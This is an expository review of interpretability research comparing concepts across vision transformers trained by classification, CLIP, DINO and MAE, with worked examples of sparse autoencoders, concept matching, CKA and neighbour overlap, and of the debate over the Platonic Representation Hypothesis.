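# Universal and unique concepts in differently trained vision transformers

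## Vision transformers, their training and what is meant by a concept

A vision transformer is a neural network that takes in an image as a sequence of small square patches and turns it into vectors, lists of numbers that a program can use to classify the image, find similar ones or match it with a caption. Engineers can train the same architecture on images with category labels, images with captions, or images alone. Researchers have begun to separate the vectors into patterns called concepts and to study which of them recur from one network to the next. A concept might be stripes or a dog's face. The number of concepts that recur determines whether the work of interpreting one network carries over to others or each network needs its own study. It also bears on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (PRH), the claim that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become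 more capable.

### From an image to activations

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer, by then the standard architecture for language, to images with as few changes as possible. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives N = HW/P² patches, so a 224 × 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a learned linear map turns into a patch token, a vector of fixed width (also 768 in the "Base" model). The model then adds a learned position vector to each token to mark where the patch came from. These position vectors start out with no information about the two-dimensional layout, so the network has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data. A vision transformer has less spatial structure built in than older convolutional networks,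 which plausibly leaves the training signal more room to shape what the network represents.

An extra token, called the class token and usually written CLS, goes in front of the patches. It corresponds to no patch and starts as the same learned vector for every image. It gathers information about the rest of the sequence layer by layer, as *Escaping the Big Data Paradigm with Compact Transformers* (2021) describes, and its final state serves as a summary of the whole image.

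The 197 tokens pass through 12 layers in the Base model. Each layer has two steps:

z′ = MSA(LN(z)) + z

z_next = MLP(LN(z′)) + z′

MSA is multi-head self-attention, which updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The MLP is a small two-layer network that transforms each token separately. LN normalises the vectors, and the "+ z" means that a layer adds to a token's vector rather than replacing it.

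An activation is the vector that a model computes at a given layer for an image or an image patch. The Base model computes 197 activations per image at each layer, or 2,364 across its 12 layers, and each has 768 numbers. A patch's activation in a late layer describes more than its own 16 × 16 pixels, because attention has repeatedly mixed in information from other patches. For example, the activation for a patch of grass beside a dog can carry information about the dog.

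Studies differ in which activations they collect. *Beyond Scalars* (Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues, 2024) goes through the network layer by layer and treats patch tokens and CLS tokens separately. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025) uses only the final layer. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (Mahner, Lam and colleagues, 2026) takes one vector per image from the penultimate layer. A finding that a model lacks some concept therefore applies only to the layer and kind of token studied, and the concept may well exist elsewhere in the same network.

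### What each kind of training rewards

The training paradigm is the kind of task and signal a model learns from. Four of them matter here.

In supervised classification, a small output network (the "head") takes the CLS token and produces a score for each category, and training raises the score of the correct one. The usual dataset is ImageNet, with 1,000 categories and about 1.3 million labelled images. The loss rewards only information that helps separate the categories. A dog's breed is the same whether it faces left or right, so the model can discard the direction. The loss doesn't reward capturing similarity between categories either. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest that a classifier may even benefit from pushing similar concepts apart, so as not to confuse them.

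CLIP and SigLIP learn from images paired with text. A text network turns each caption into a vector, and contrastive training moves an image's vector towards its own caption's vector and away from the vectors of other captions. This rewards the model for keeping information that captions tend to mention, which goes well beyond a list of 1,000 categories and can include activities, places or visible writing. The model gets little reward for keeping details that captions rarely mention, such as the exact tilt of a tabletop.

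DINO uses no labels or text. It makes several altered views of one image, for instance by cropping and recolouring, and trains a "student" network to give the same output for one view as a "teacher" network gives for another, a method called self-distillation. This training favours keeping information that survives the alterations and dropping information that they change, so the choice of alterations determines what counts as noise. DINOv2 adds a patch-level task in which the student predicts the teacher's output for patches hidden from the student. This encourages the model to keep information tied to particular places in the image. Thasarathan and colleagues argue that matching views and crops favours geometric consistency across viewpoints and, together with the patch-level task, would make DINOv2 sensitive to perspective. They offer this explanation after the fact and did not test it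 by changing the objective.

Masked autoencoders (MAE) have the training objective least related to labels. Part of each image is hidden, and the network learns to reconstruct the missing pixels. Colour, texture, edges and layout all help with this. An object's category helps only to the extent that it narrows down what the hidden pixels look like, and two animals with the same label may have quite different pixels.

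A network can retain information that its training loss does not reward. A classifier, for example, can carry a good deal of information about colour or position because nothing in training forced it out. Training paradigms also tend to use different data. Of the four models that Vielhaben and colleagues compare, the supervised one, DINO and MAE all learned from ImageNet, while CLIP learned from a separate collection of images and text called WebImageText. A concept that appears only in CLIP may therefore come from the captions or from the different images.

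### Three working definitions of a concept

In this literature, a concept is a recurring pattern in a model's activations. The definitions otherwise differ in ways that affect the results.

The most common definition of a concept is a direction in the space of activations. Each activation is a point in 768-dimensional space, and the farther it lies along the stripes direction, the more strongly the model represents stripes. Thasarathan and colleagues use this definition. One patch can contain several concepts, so the activation for a striped cat by a window can be the sum of a stripes vector, a cat vector and a window vector.

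Vielhaben and colleagues object that this assumes a lot about the shape of the data. Activations that belong together might lie along a curved sheet, and distance along a straight line would then be a poor measure of how close a patch is to the concept. They define a concept as a manifold, a possibly curved, low-dimensional surface within the activation space, and represent it by the cloud of patch activations that lie on it. To find these clouds, they compress the activations to at most 50 dimensions and search for dense clusters. They then give each patch a score between 0 and 1 for each cluster, which they read as the probability that the patch belongs to it. The clustering can discard patches in thinly sampled regions as noise, so it may miss a concept that has too few examples in the sample.

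Mahner and colleagues find concepts in the similarities between images instead of in the activation space itself. For each model they build a matrix S that records how similar the model's activations are for every pair of 22,248 images. They then fit a matrix W with no negative entries such that S ≈ WWᵀ. Each row of W belongs to an image, and each of its 50 columns is a concept, which they call a dimension. The similarity of images i and j is roughly the sum over all dimensions k of W_ik × W_jk, so two images are similar when they both have high weights on the same dimensions. A concept is therefore a list of images with weights. One dimension might give high weights to images of food and zero to nearly all others.

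This last definition makes concepts from different models directly comparable, because every model's dimensions refer to the same images, whereas a direction in one model's coordinates has no natural angle to a direction in another's. However, the definition loses detail. A feature that hardly varies across the chosen images contributes little to their similarities and can drop out, and one vector per image cannot show which part of the picture a dimension responds to. Mahner and colleagues also acknowledge that their factorisation cannot recover features that a model stores in superposition, where a network packs more features into its activations than it has coordinates.

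### Dictionary learning and the sparse autoencoder

Superposition is the main reason why researchers do not simply read off one coordinate at a time. A single coordinate, or neuron, often responds to several unrelated things. Dictionary learning looks for a better set of vectors in which to write the activations. Collect n activations of width d as the rows of a matrix A. The aim is to find a dictionary D, whose m rows are the concept vectors, and a code Z, which states how much of each concept every activation contains, so that

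A ≈ ZD, with at most K non-zero entries in each row of Z.

A has n rows and d columns, Z has n rows and m columns, and D has m rows and d columns. The dictionary is normally overcomplete, meaning m is larger than d. Thasarathan and colleagues use 6,144 entries, eight times the width of a Base-size transformer.

Without the limit K, an overcomplete dictionary would be nearly useless, because endless combinations of its vectors could rebuild the same activation. For example, suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary holds three vectors, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), with K = 1. The activation (1.2, 1.6) is twice the third vector, so its code is (0, 0, 2). With only the first two vectors, the code would need two nonzero entries. The activation (3, 0.1) is not a multiple of any of the vectors, so its best code, (3, 0, 0), rebuilds it as (3, 0) and loses the 0.1. Learning a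 dictionary means choosing the vectors so that such losses are small over the whole dataset.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that does this by gradient descent. In the TopK variant, an encoder computes

Z = TopK(W_enc(A − b)),

where W_enc and b are learned and TopK keeps the K largest entries in each row and sets the others to zero. The decoder multiplies Z by D. Training minimises the size of the error A − ZD. Nobody tells the network what the concepts are. Researchers look afterwards at the images or patches on which an entry is most active and give it a name such as "bolts" or "dog face", and the name is their reading of the evidence.

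An SAE is trained to reduce the error in reconstructing activations, so it may have no entry for a weak or rare pattern, which contributes little to that error. When two models are compared, a missing entry is therefore only weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

### Deciding that two concepts are the same

A shared concept is one found, by a stated criterion, in at least two of the models compared. A universal concept is found in all or nearly all of them, and a unique concept in only one. These labels depend on which models are compared. Adding a fourth model to a comparison of three can turn a unique concept into a shared one, but it can't make a shared concept unique. A concept common to the first three may also be missing from the fourth. In a comparison of three models, "unique to DINOv2" therefore means only that the concept wasn't found in the other two.

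The criterion requires pairing concepts across models, because each method lists its concepts in an arbitrary order, so entry 12 in one dictionary need not correspond to entry 12 in another. The simplest approach, greedy matching, pairs each concept in model A with the most similar concept in model B, so several concepts in A can be paired with the same concept in B. One-to-one matching uses each concept at most once and maximizes the total similarity of the pairs, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best pairing without trying them all.

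Suppose model A has separate concepts for dog faces and cat faces, while model B has one concept for animal faces and one for grass. The similarities are as follows.

| | Animal face (B) | Grass (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Dog face (A) | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Cat face (A) | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Greedy matching sends both faces to "animal face" and reports an average of 0.75. One-to-one matching chooses between two pairings, with totals of 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 and 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8. It takes the higher total, which pairs cat faces with grass and gives an average of 0.5. Greedy matching hides the fact that model B does not distinguish cats from dogs, while one-to-one matching makes cat faces seem absent from model B, which clearly responds to them. One-to-one matching is the stricter test of whether two models divide the world up in the same way, but it understates agreement wherever one model's concepts are finer than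 the other's.

One-to-one matching also gives every concept a partner when the two lists are equally long, however poor the match, so having a partner is not evidence that the two concepts correspond. Their similarity score has to beat chance, which can be surprisingly high. Mahner and colleagues compare dimensions by squared cosine similarity, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for the same pattern. Because all their loadings are zero or positive, unrelated dimensions still overlap somewhat. For example, two dimensions with loadings (1, 1, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0, 1) over four images have a squared cosine of about 0.44. This is below the chance average of 0.58, obtained by randomly shuffling the second list, because two lists made up mostly of ones overlap in any order. For two dimensions that each pick out a single image, the chance average is only 0.25.

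The shuffled score, or permutation null, is the score that remains after shuffling which image goes with which activation. Shuffling destroys the correspondence between images but preserves each dimension's spread of values, so dense and sparse dimensions each get an appropriate chance level. Mahner and colleagues calibrate their scores against this null, so that 0 means chance and values near 1 mean that other models consistently recover the dimension. Beating the null shows only that two concepts respond to some of the same images, which could be because both are sensitive to bright backgrounds.

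### Why one similarity score is not enough

Most comparisons of representations produce a single number for each pair of models. Vielhaben and colleagues object that this number does not distinguish common features from unique ones. Suppose two models have four concepts each, already paired by one-to-one matching.

| | Models A and B | Models C and D |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Concept 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
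| Concept 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Concept 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shared at a threshold of 0.4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Shared at a threshold of 0.8 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The averages are identical, but the two pairs of models are very different. A and B have loosely similar versions of every concept, while C and D agree perfectly on half of their concepts and have nothing in common in the other half. An interpretation would therefore transfer safely between C and D for two concepts, but not fully reliably between A and B for any.

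The last two rows show that the number of shared concepts depends on the threshold for counting a concept as shared. A and B share more concepts than C and D under a lenient threshold, but none under a strict one. Interpreting a count therefore requires knowing both the threshold and how the scores are spread. The universality score of a single dimension is ambiguous in a similar way. Mahner and colleagues define it as the dimension's average match over all the other models, so a middling score could come from a fair match in every model or an excellent match in half of them.

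### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis for concepts

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) holds that neural networks trained with different objectives, on different data and on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. Its formal statement concerns similarity structure, so two models agree when they place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart. The statement does not mention concepts, and *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) points out that similarity scores for whole representations do not identify which features two systems share. Evidence for or against the original claim therefore does not settle whether models share concepts. Applied to concepts, the hypothesis could mean at least three things.

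In the most demanding version of universality, models end up with the same full inventory of concepts. Dhimoila and colleagues adopt something close to this as a working assumption, namely that independently trained models, even across different domains, learn to recover the same concept space. On this view, a unique concept is a sign of incomplete training or a faulty method. This is a stronger claim than that two models hold the same information. One model might represent "striped" and "furry" on separate directions while another represents two mixtures of them. A linear map would translate either model's activations into the other's, but their concepts would not match one to one.

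In a weaker version of the claim, all or nearly all models share a core set of concepts, and each model adds others of its own. This version allows for unique concepts, but it risks being compatible with almost any result, since any two working vision models probably respond to edges and to patches of blue. To be informative, it has to specify roughly how large the core is, how much of each model's activations the core accounts for, and whether the core includes concepts beyond those that the images alone would force any network to learn.

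The remaining version is that the shared portion grows as models become more capable. This is the closest to what Huh and colleagues wrote, since they expect alignment to rise with scale and competence. Testing it requires measuring sharing in both weaker and stronger models, so comparing a few strong models isn't enough. The size of the shared portion today doesn't show whether it is growing. It also matters whether "portion" means a count or a fraction. If a weaker pair of models shares 40 of 50 concepts and a stronger pair shares 100 of 200, the number of shared concepts rises but the fraction falls from 80% to 50%.

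Huh and colleagues acknowledge that representations built on different sensors may never become identical, because the sensors can capture different information. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour. This limit hardly applies between vision transformers, since they all take in pixels. But their training signals differ, and each signal leads a model to discard different information from the image. The same-inventory version requires these differences to disappear eventually, while the common-core version allows them to persist.

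## The claim that representations converge, measured on whole representations

The measurements behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis compare whole representations rather than individual concepts. Huh and colleagues built on earlier experiments with model stitching. In these experiments, researchers attach the later layers of one network to the early layers of another and train only a simple connecting layer. If the combined network still performs well, the two networks represent images in compatible ways at the join. In 2015 Lenc and Vedaldi joined a network trained on ImageNet to one trained on Places-365, a collection of scene photographs. The combined network still performed well, and early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Bansal and colleagues later found that networks trained without labels align closely with supervised ones. Other researchers had observed that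 alignment grows with model size. Huh and colleagues tested this on a large, mixed collection of models and proposed that the growth has an endpoint.

### Neighbour overlap and centred kernel alignment

Because the coordinates of two models do not correspond, the scores in this debate compare which images lie close together in each model.

To compute mutual nearest-neighbour overlap (mKNN), run the same n images through models A and B. For each image i, list the k images whose activations are closest to it in model A, N_A(i), and in model B, N_B(i). The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share:

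mKNN = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

For example, suppose each model places five images on a line. Model A has a husky at 0, a wolf at 1, a cat at 3, a car at 10 and a truck at 12. Model B, which responds partly to snow in the background, has the wolf at 0, the husky at 1, the truck at 3, the cat at 10 and the car at 12. With k = 2, each image's nearest neighbours are as follows.

| Image | Neighbours in A | Neighbours in B | Shared |
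|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | wolf, cat | wolf, truck | 1 |
| Wolf | husky, cat | husky, truck | 1 |
| Cat | wolf, husky | car, truck | 0 |
| Car | truck, cat | cat, truck | 2 |
| Truck | car, cat | husky, wolf | 0 |

The models share 4 of 10 neighbours, so their score is 0.4. This is below chance, since two unrelated models would average k/(n − 1) = 2/4 = 0.5. With 1,024 images and k = 10, chance is only about 0.01.

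Centred kernel alignment (CKA) uses every pair of images. Let X and Y hold the two models' activations for the same n images, one image per row, with each column's mean subtracted. Linear CKA is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. There is an equivalent way to compute it that is easier to picture. Build each model's n × n table of similarities between images, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and take the cosine between the two tables. CKA is 1 when one model's activations are a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other's, and 0 when the two have no linear relationship at all.

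Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They switched to neighbour overlap, reasoning that the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. This reason is sensible, but the main evidence for the hypothesis therefore comes from the score that showed the trend more clearly. When they varied k, the number of nearest neighbours considered, in a hybrid of the two scores, the trend was clearest for small k.

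### Alignment among vision models and with language models

The vision comparison covered 78 networks. Seventeen were vision transformers, from tiny to giant, trained by classification, MAE, DINO or CLIP. The other 61 were ResNets, a family of convolutional networks. Sixty of these were trained contrastively on various real and synthetic image collections, and one had random weights. To measure competence, Huh and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each of 19 tasks on each network's representation. They counted a task as solved if the network reached at least 80% of the best result among the 78. They then grouped the networks by the number of tasks solved and averaged the neighbour overlap within each group, using 1,000 images from Places-365 and k = 10.

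Networks that solved more tasks were more alike. The weak ones differed from the strong ones and from one another. But this is a correlation across a very uneven collection. The weak groups probably contain many of the ResNets trained on synthetic images, which differ in their training data as well as their competence. The strong networks may be alike partly because they learned from similar photographs. The result is also weak evidence on whether training paradigms matter among strong models, since only 17 of the 78 networks were transformers.

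To compare vision models with language models, Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model processed each image and a language model processed its caption. Each model produced one vector per image-caption pair, so the same neighbour score could be used. The language models came from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, and the vision models were transformers trained by ImageNet-21K classification, MAE, DINOv2 or CLIP. For each vision model and language model compared, Huh and colleagues scored every layer of one against every layer of the other and kept the highest score.

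Alignment rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted text. CLIP, which was trained on captions, scored higher than the others, as expected, and its alignment fell after further training on ImageNet labels. But the scores reached only 0.16, which is about 16 times chance and means that fewer than two of an image's ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this and a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference between the models. Part of it seems to come from captions leaving things out, because alignment increased when they used more detailed captions.

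### Why larger models can score higher by chance

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that two features of such comparisons raise the scores of larger models even when those models have no more in common than smaller ones do.

CKA can be high for unrelated models if their width, the number of coordinates in an activation, is large. Suppose two models each assign a random vector to each of 1,024 images. With few coordinates, some images land close together by chance, and these are different images in each model. With many thousands of coordinates, nearly all the vectors are almost at right angles, so each image is similar only to itself. The two models then have nearly identical similarity tables, and CKA approaches 1. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of CKA grows roughly as d/n, where d is the width and n the number of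 images. In the comparison of vision and language models, this ratio ran from 0.19 to 8. Width also inflates CKA for models that do share something. In one of their constructions, half of each model's variance is common to both and the true CKA is 0.25, but the measured value still tends to 1 as width increases with n fixed. The chance level of overlap between k nearest neighbours, k/(n − 1), does not depend on width.

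The other feature is depth. Deeper models offer more pairs of layers to choose from. Comparing a 12-layer model with a 32-layer one gives 384 pairs, and the highest of 384 noisy scores will usually be well above the average. In simulations with no shared signal, the highest CKA was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with 2.

Gröger and colleagues correct both problems with a permutation null. They shuffle which caption goes with which image, using the same shuffle for every layer, recompute the scores for all pairs of layers and record the highest. Repeating this several hundred times shows what the whole procedure produces by chance. They take the 95th percentile of these results as a threshold τ and rescale the observed score s:

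s_cal = max((s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

A score at or below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. For example, suppose a small language model scores 0.60 against a threshold of 0.50, and a larger one scores 0.70 against a threshold of 0.65. Their calibrated scores are 0.20 and 0.14, so the larger model looks less aligned than the smaller one after calibration.

They applied this to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision transformers, using the 1,024 Wikipedia images. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's capability. Unbiased CKA is CKA with a built-in correction for small samples. Procrustes similarity measures how closely one set of activations fits the other after the best rotation. Gröger and colleagues computed it only for the four DINOv2 models.

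| Similarity score | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trend in neighbour overlap barely changes after calibration, while the trends in the other scores shrink a great deal. Gröger and colleagues describe the latter as largely disappearing. This is fair for unbiased CKA, but a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend. These correlations also measure how consistently a score rises, not how far, which may be why Huh and colleagues saw only a weak trend in CKA where the table gives 0.86. Calibration weakened the evidence that CKA grows with capability, but all 204 pairs still agreed more than chance would predict on both kinds of score.

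Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships. This is weaker than the Platonic version, because models can share neighbours without having the same overall geometry, while the same overall geometry guarantees the same neighbours. They add that models share neighbours but not the distances between them. Their evidence is that a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close images showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs of models. However, this measure gives nearly every pair of different images a similarity of about zero, so it may miss moderate agreement about distance.

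The 204 pairs all match a vision model with a language model, so the test did not cover the trend among the 78 vision models, which matters more here. That trend was measured by neighbour overlap, whose chance level does not rise with width, so inflation from width is unlikely to explain it. The differences in training data may still explain it.

### Two replies about what converges

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) question whether the convergence is only local. They point out that neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which images are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The contrast that Gröger and colleagues found could come from either difference.

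To separate them, You and colleagues needed a global score that does not depend on distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n images into one network with the smallest total length. Their score is the fraction of links that two models' trees share, regardless of length. On the same 204 pairs, calibrated tree overlap generally rose with model size, much as neighbour overlap did, and the two scores ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). You and colleagues conclude that relational structure converges globally as well as locally.

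They then required distances to agree too. After putting both models' distances on a common scale, they gave each shared link a weight

w = exp(−|log d_A − log d_B| / t),

where d_A and d_B are the link's lengths in the two models and a smaller t makes the test stricter. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and below 0.0001 at t = 0.01. The average alignment fell as follows, as a share of its value without the distance requirement.

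| t | Neighbour overlap | Tree overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Some fall is inevitable, because a stricter test can only lower the weights. The figures for t = 1 and t = 0.1 are what we would expect if shared links differed in length by very roughly 10 to 20%, so the distances are fairly similar. The better evidence against convergence in distance is that the rise with model size flattened as the test became stricter, at both local and global scales. The two scales differed mainly at the extreme of t = 0.0001, where neighbour overlap was still above chance for 89.7% of pairs, compared with 40.2% for tree overlap.

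Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute how Gröger and colleagues interpret CKA and how You and colleagues interpret the trees. They prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each image to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. Tree overlap is therefore mostly neighbour overlap with k = 1, which would explain why the two scores agree so closely. There are more remaining shared links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that they increase with model size. The trees therefore give You and colleagues much less evidence for convergence at the global scale.

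Their objection about CKA concerns the calibration. For a single pair of layers, they derive the average CKA after shuffling:

chance CKA = √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1)

P is a layer's effective dimension, which is high when the activations vary about equally in many directions and low when a few directions dominate. With 1,024 images, two layers of effective dimension 100 have a chance CKA of about 0.10, and two of effective dimension 400 have a chance CKA of about 0.39. Taking the highest score over all layers sets the threshold near the chance level of the layers with the highest effective dimension, which may not be the layers where the two models agree best. If that chance level grows faster with model size than the observed score does, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one even though the models' representations are unchanged.

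This happened in the LLaMA-1 family, where the trend in CKA went from 0.68 before calibration to −0.85 after. Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from the features of single models, without using any measure of agreement between the vision and language models. When they fixed the layers in advance, at mid depth or at the last layer, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

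That seems right, though it doesn't restore the original evidence. Taking a raw maximum still inflates the score by an amount that depends on the model, and a trend that keeps its sign may be small. The explanation also fits some results better than others. Unbiased CKA has a chance level of zero at every layer, so by Shi and colleagues' argument, calibration should hardly change its trend. Yet Gröger and colleagues found that the trend fell from 0.65 to −0.01 after calibration.

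A neighbour-overlap score of 0.16 describes agreement at one level of detail, which depends on k and the number of images. Each image's ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of a set of 1,024 images but only 0.001% of a million, so in the larger set they lie much closer to the image and the test is much finer. In *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), Koepke and colleagues found that the overlap between vision and language models collapses on much larger image sets when k stays the same, and concluded that the shared structure is coarse. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to the change of scale. In their own tests, the overlap stayed nearly stable when k grew in proportion to the number of images.

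### Why the dispute does not settle the question for concepts

If two models had a CKA of exactly 1, one model's activations would be a rotated and rescaled copy of the other's, and a concept method applied to both should find the same concepts, apart from any randomness in the method. Actual models score well below 1, and a score between 0 and 1 can arise in many ways.

Suppose two models each represent ten concepts along orthogonal directions, and share only "dog" and "car". Both models are given three images of dogs and three of cars. "Dog" has a value of 4 for dogs and 0 for cars, and "car" the reverse. The other eight concepts vary between 0 and 1. The two shared concepts put a squared distance of 32 between any dog and any car, while the other eight add at most 8 between two dogs or two cars. With k = 2, each dog's nearest neighbours in both models are therefore the other two dogs,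 and each car's are the other two cars. Neighbour overlap is 1, although the models share only two of their ten concepts. With k = 1, the unshared concepts would determine which of the other dogs is closest, so the overlap could be much lower. Agreement at small k is therefore more informative about fine distinctions, but agreement on ten neighbours among 1,024 images may still reflect fairly broad ones.

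CKA has a similar weakness because it gives most weight to the concepts that vary most. Suppose two models have ten uncorrelated concepts each but share only one. If the shared concept has a variance of 4 and all the others have a variance of 1, CKA is 4² / (4² + 9) = 0.64. If the shared concept's variance rises to 9, CKA rises to 0.90, and the models seem to converge even though they still share only one concept. So even an undisputed upward trend would not show that larger models share more concepts, because the same few could account for more of the variation.

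The scores can also be low when models share concepts. For example, two models might represent a red ball, a red cube, a green ball and a green cube using the same two concepts, colour and shape. In model A, colour separates the objects by 2 and shape by 1, and in model B these distances are swapped. The red ball's nearest neighbour is then the red cube in model A and the green ball in model B. Each of the other objects also has a different nearest neighbour in the two models, so neighbour overlap with k = 1 is 0, and CKA is only 0.47.

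Moving from whole representations to concepts requires a further assumption. Methods that align whole representations allow two models to differ by, for instance, a rotation. Dictionary learning, as Dhimoila and colleagues note, instead assumes that the representation the models share is sparse. This assumption can fail even if the models agree closely on similarities, and the dictionary entries might then not correspond to anything the models have in common.

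*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot solve the disjunction problem, the philosophical problem of saying whether something that responds to both dogs and wolves represents dogs, wolves or "dog or wolf". Two models could place the same huskies and wolves together, one because of their fur and the other because of the snow behind them. Huh and colleagues do cite one result about individual units, the "Rosetta neurons" of Dravid and colleagues (2023), which respond to the same patterns across a range of vision models. These neurons show that some features recur, but not what fraction of a model's concepts those features represent.

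## Four vision transformers compared by clusters of patches

Vielhaben and colleagues first find the concepts in each model, then compare those concepts instead of whole representations. Their four models are vision transformers with the same architecture: a supervised model, CLIP, DINO and MAE. The preprint dates from December 2024, and they published a later version at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference.

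### From activations to clusters

The analysis of each layer starts from 315,770 activations, one from each of about a quarter of ImageNet's training images. Each activation is a vector that pools several patch tokens. A detail that fills only a small part of most images, such as an eye, may therefore be too rare or too diluted in the sample to form a concept.

The next step reduces the number of coordinates with UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep each point close to its original neighbours. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method to language models and reports keeping the same settings, so the details below come from that paper. UMAP links each activation to its 30 nearest neighbours, with stronger links to the closer ones. It then places all the points in a space of 50 dimensions and moves them until linked points lie close together and unlinked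 points lie apart. This preserves neighbourhoods fairly well but can change long distances a great deal.

An algorithm called HDBSCAN then searches the 50-dimensional space for crowded regions. For each point it measures the core distance, which is the distance to the point's 50th nearest neighbour and is small in a crowd. It replaces the ordinary distance d between two points a and b with

max(core(a), core(b), d(a, b)),

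which moves points in thinly populated regions away from everything else. HDBSCAN joins all the points into one network and cuts the links, longest first, so that the data fall apart into pieces. A piece counts as a cluster only if it has at least 50 points. The method keeps the clusters that it cannot split any further and treats every point outside them as noise.

Nobody chooses the number of concepts in advance, but the clustering settings affect how fine the concepts are. Dog faces and cat faces become two concepts if a model places them in two dense regions with only a few patches in between, but one concept if it spreads them evenly over a single region.

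Finally, each activation receives a membership score between 0 and 1 for every cluster. A patch in the middle of a zebra-stripe cluster might score 0.9 for that cluster and 0 for the rest. An activation's scores can add up to less than 1, and the remainder represents noise or uncertainty.

Most patches are classed as noise. According to Specht and colleagues, the clusters typically cover only about 0.2 of the data in vision models, which would leave about 63,000 of the 315,770 activations in any concept. The comparison between models therefore covers only the densest fifth of each model's activations, and the images in that fifth may differ from model to model. The clusters are reasonably distinct, scoring about 0.5 on an index of separation that runs from −1 to 1. A patch can also count as noise because it contains several things. An activation that mixes grass, fur and shadow may lie between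 the dense regions for all three, even though the model represents each of them.

### Comparing clusters through pairs of patches

Because the coordinates of two models do not correspond, the comparison uses the Rand index, the fraction of patch pairs that are in the same cluster in both models or in different clusters in both.

Suppose model A puts two zebra patches in one cluster and two grass patches in another. Model B puts both zebra patches and the first grass patch in one cluster and leaves the second grass patch by itself. Both models group the zebra patches together and separate each of them from the second grass patch, so they match on three of the six pairs of patches. They differ on the three pairs that include the first grass patch. The Rand index is therefore 3/6 = 0.5.

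Membership scores between 0 and 1 require a generalised version, which Hüllermeier and colleagues proposed in 2012. Let P_ic be the membership of patch i in concept c of the first model, and let Q hold the memberships for the second. In the form that Specht and colleagues give, the similarity of patches i and j in the first model is

s_P(i, j) = 1 − ½ Σ_c |P_ic − P_jc|,

and the alignment of the two models is

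1 − the average of |s_P(i, j) − s_Q(i, j)| over all pairs of patches.

For example, if a model has two concepts, and two patches have memberships (0.9, 0) and (0.7, 0.1) in them, the patches' similarity is 1 − ½(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.85. If the same two patches have a similarity of 0.6 in the other model, the pair adds 0.25 to the total disagreement.

To get from this to individual concepts, Vielhaben and colleagues apply the same idea to one concept α from the first model and one concept β from the second:

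distance(α, β) = the average of | |P_iα − P_jα| − |Q_iβ − Q_jβ| | over all pairs of patches.

The distance is 0 when the two concepts have the same memberships. Specht and colleagues include an extra factor of ½, which doesn't change the order of the distances. One-to-one matching on this distance then pairs the concepts of the two models. Concepts with a close partner count as universal, and the rest count as unique.

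### Where the four models agree

Vielhaben and colleagues find that the four models are more similar in their early layers than in their late ones. DINO and MAE are the closest pair. Both were trained on ImageNet, but so was the supervised model, so the choice of images does not explain why DINO is closer to MAE than to the supervised model. DINO and MAE were trained on quite different tasks, but both without labels or text, which may matter more than the particular task. However, the comparison includes only one model of each kind, and a method that predicts one model's concepts from another's activations could rank the pairs differently.

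At layer 6, DINO and MAE both have a concept for blurriness and one for zebra stripes. The blurriness match is more surprising, because blur is a property of the photograph rather than of the things in it, and neither model's training objective specifically targets it. But some concepts for complex textures in one model have no good match in the other.

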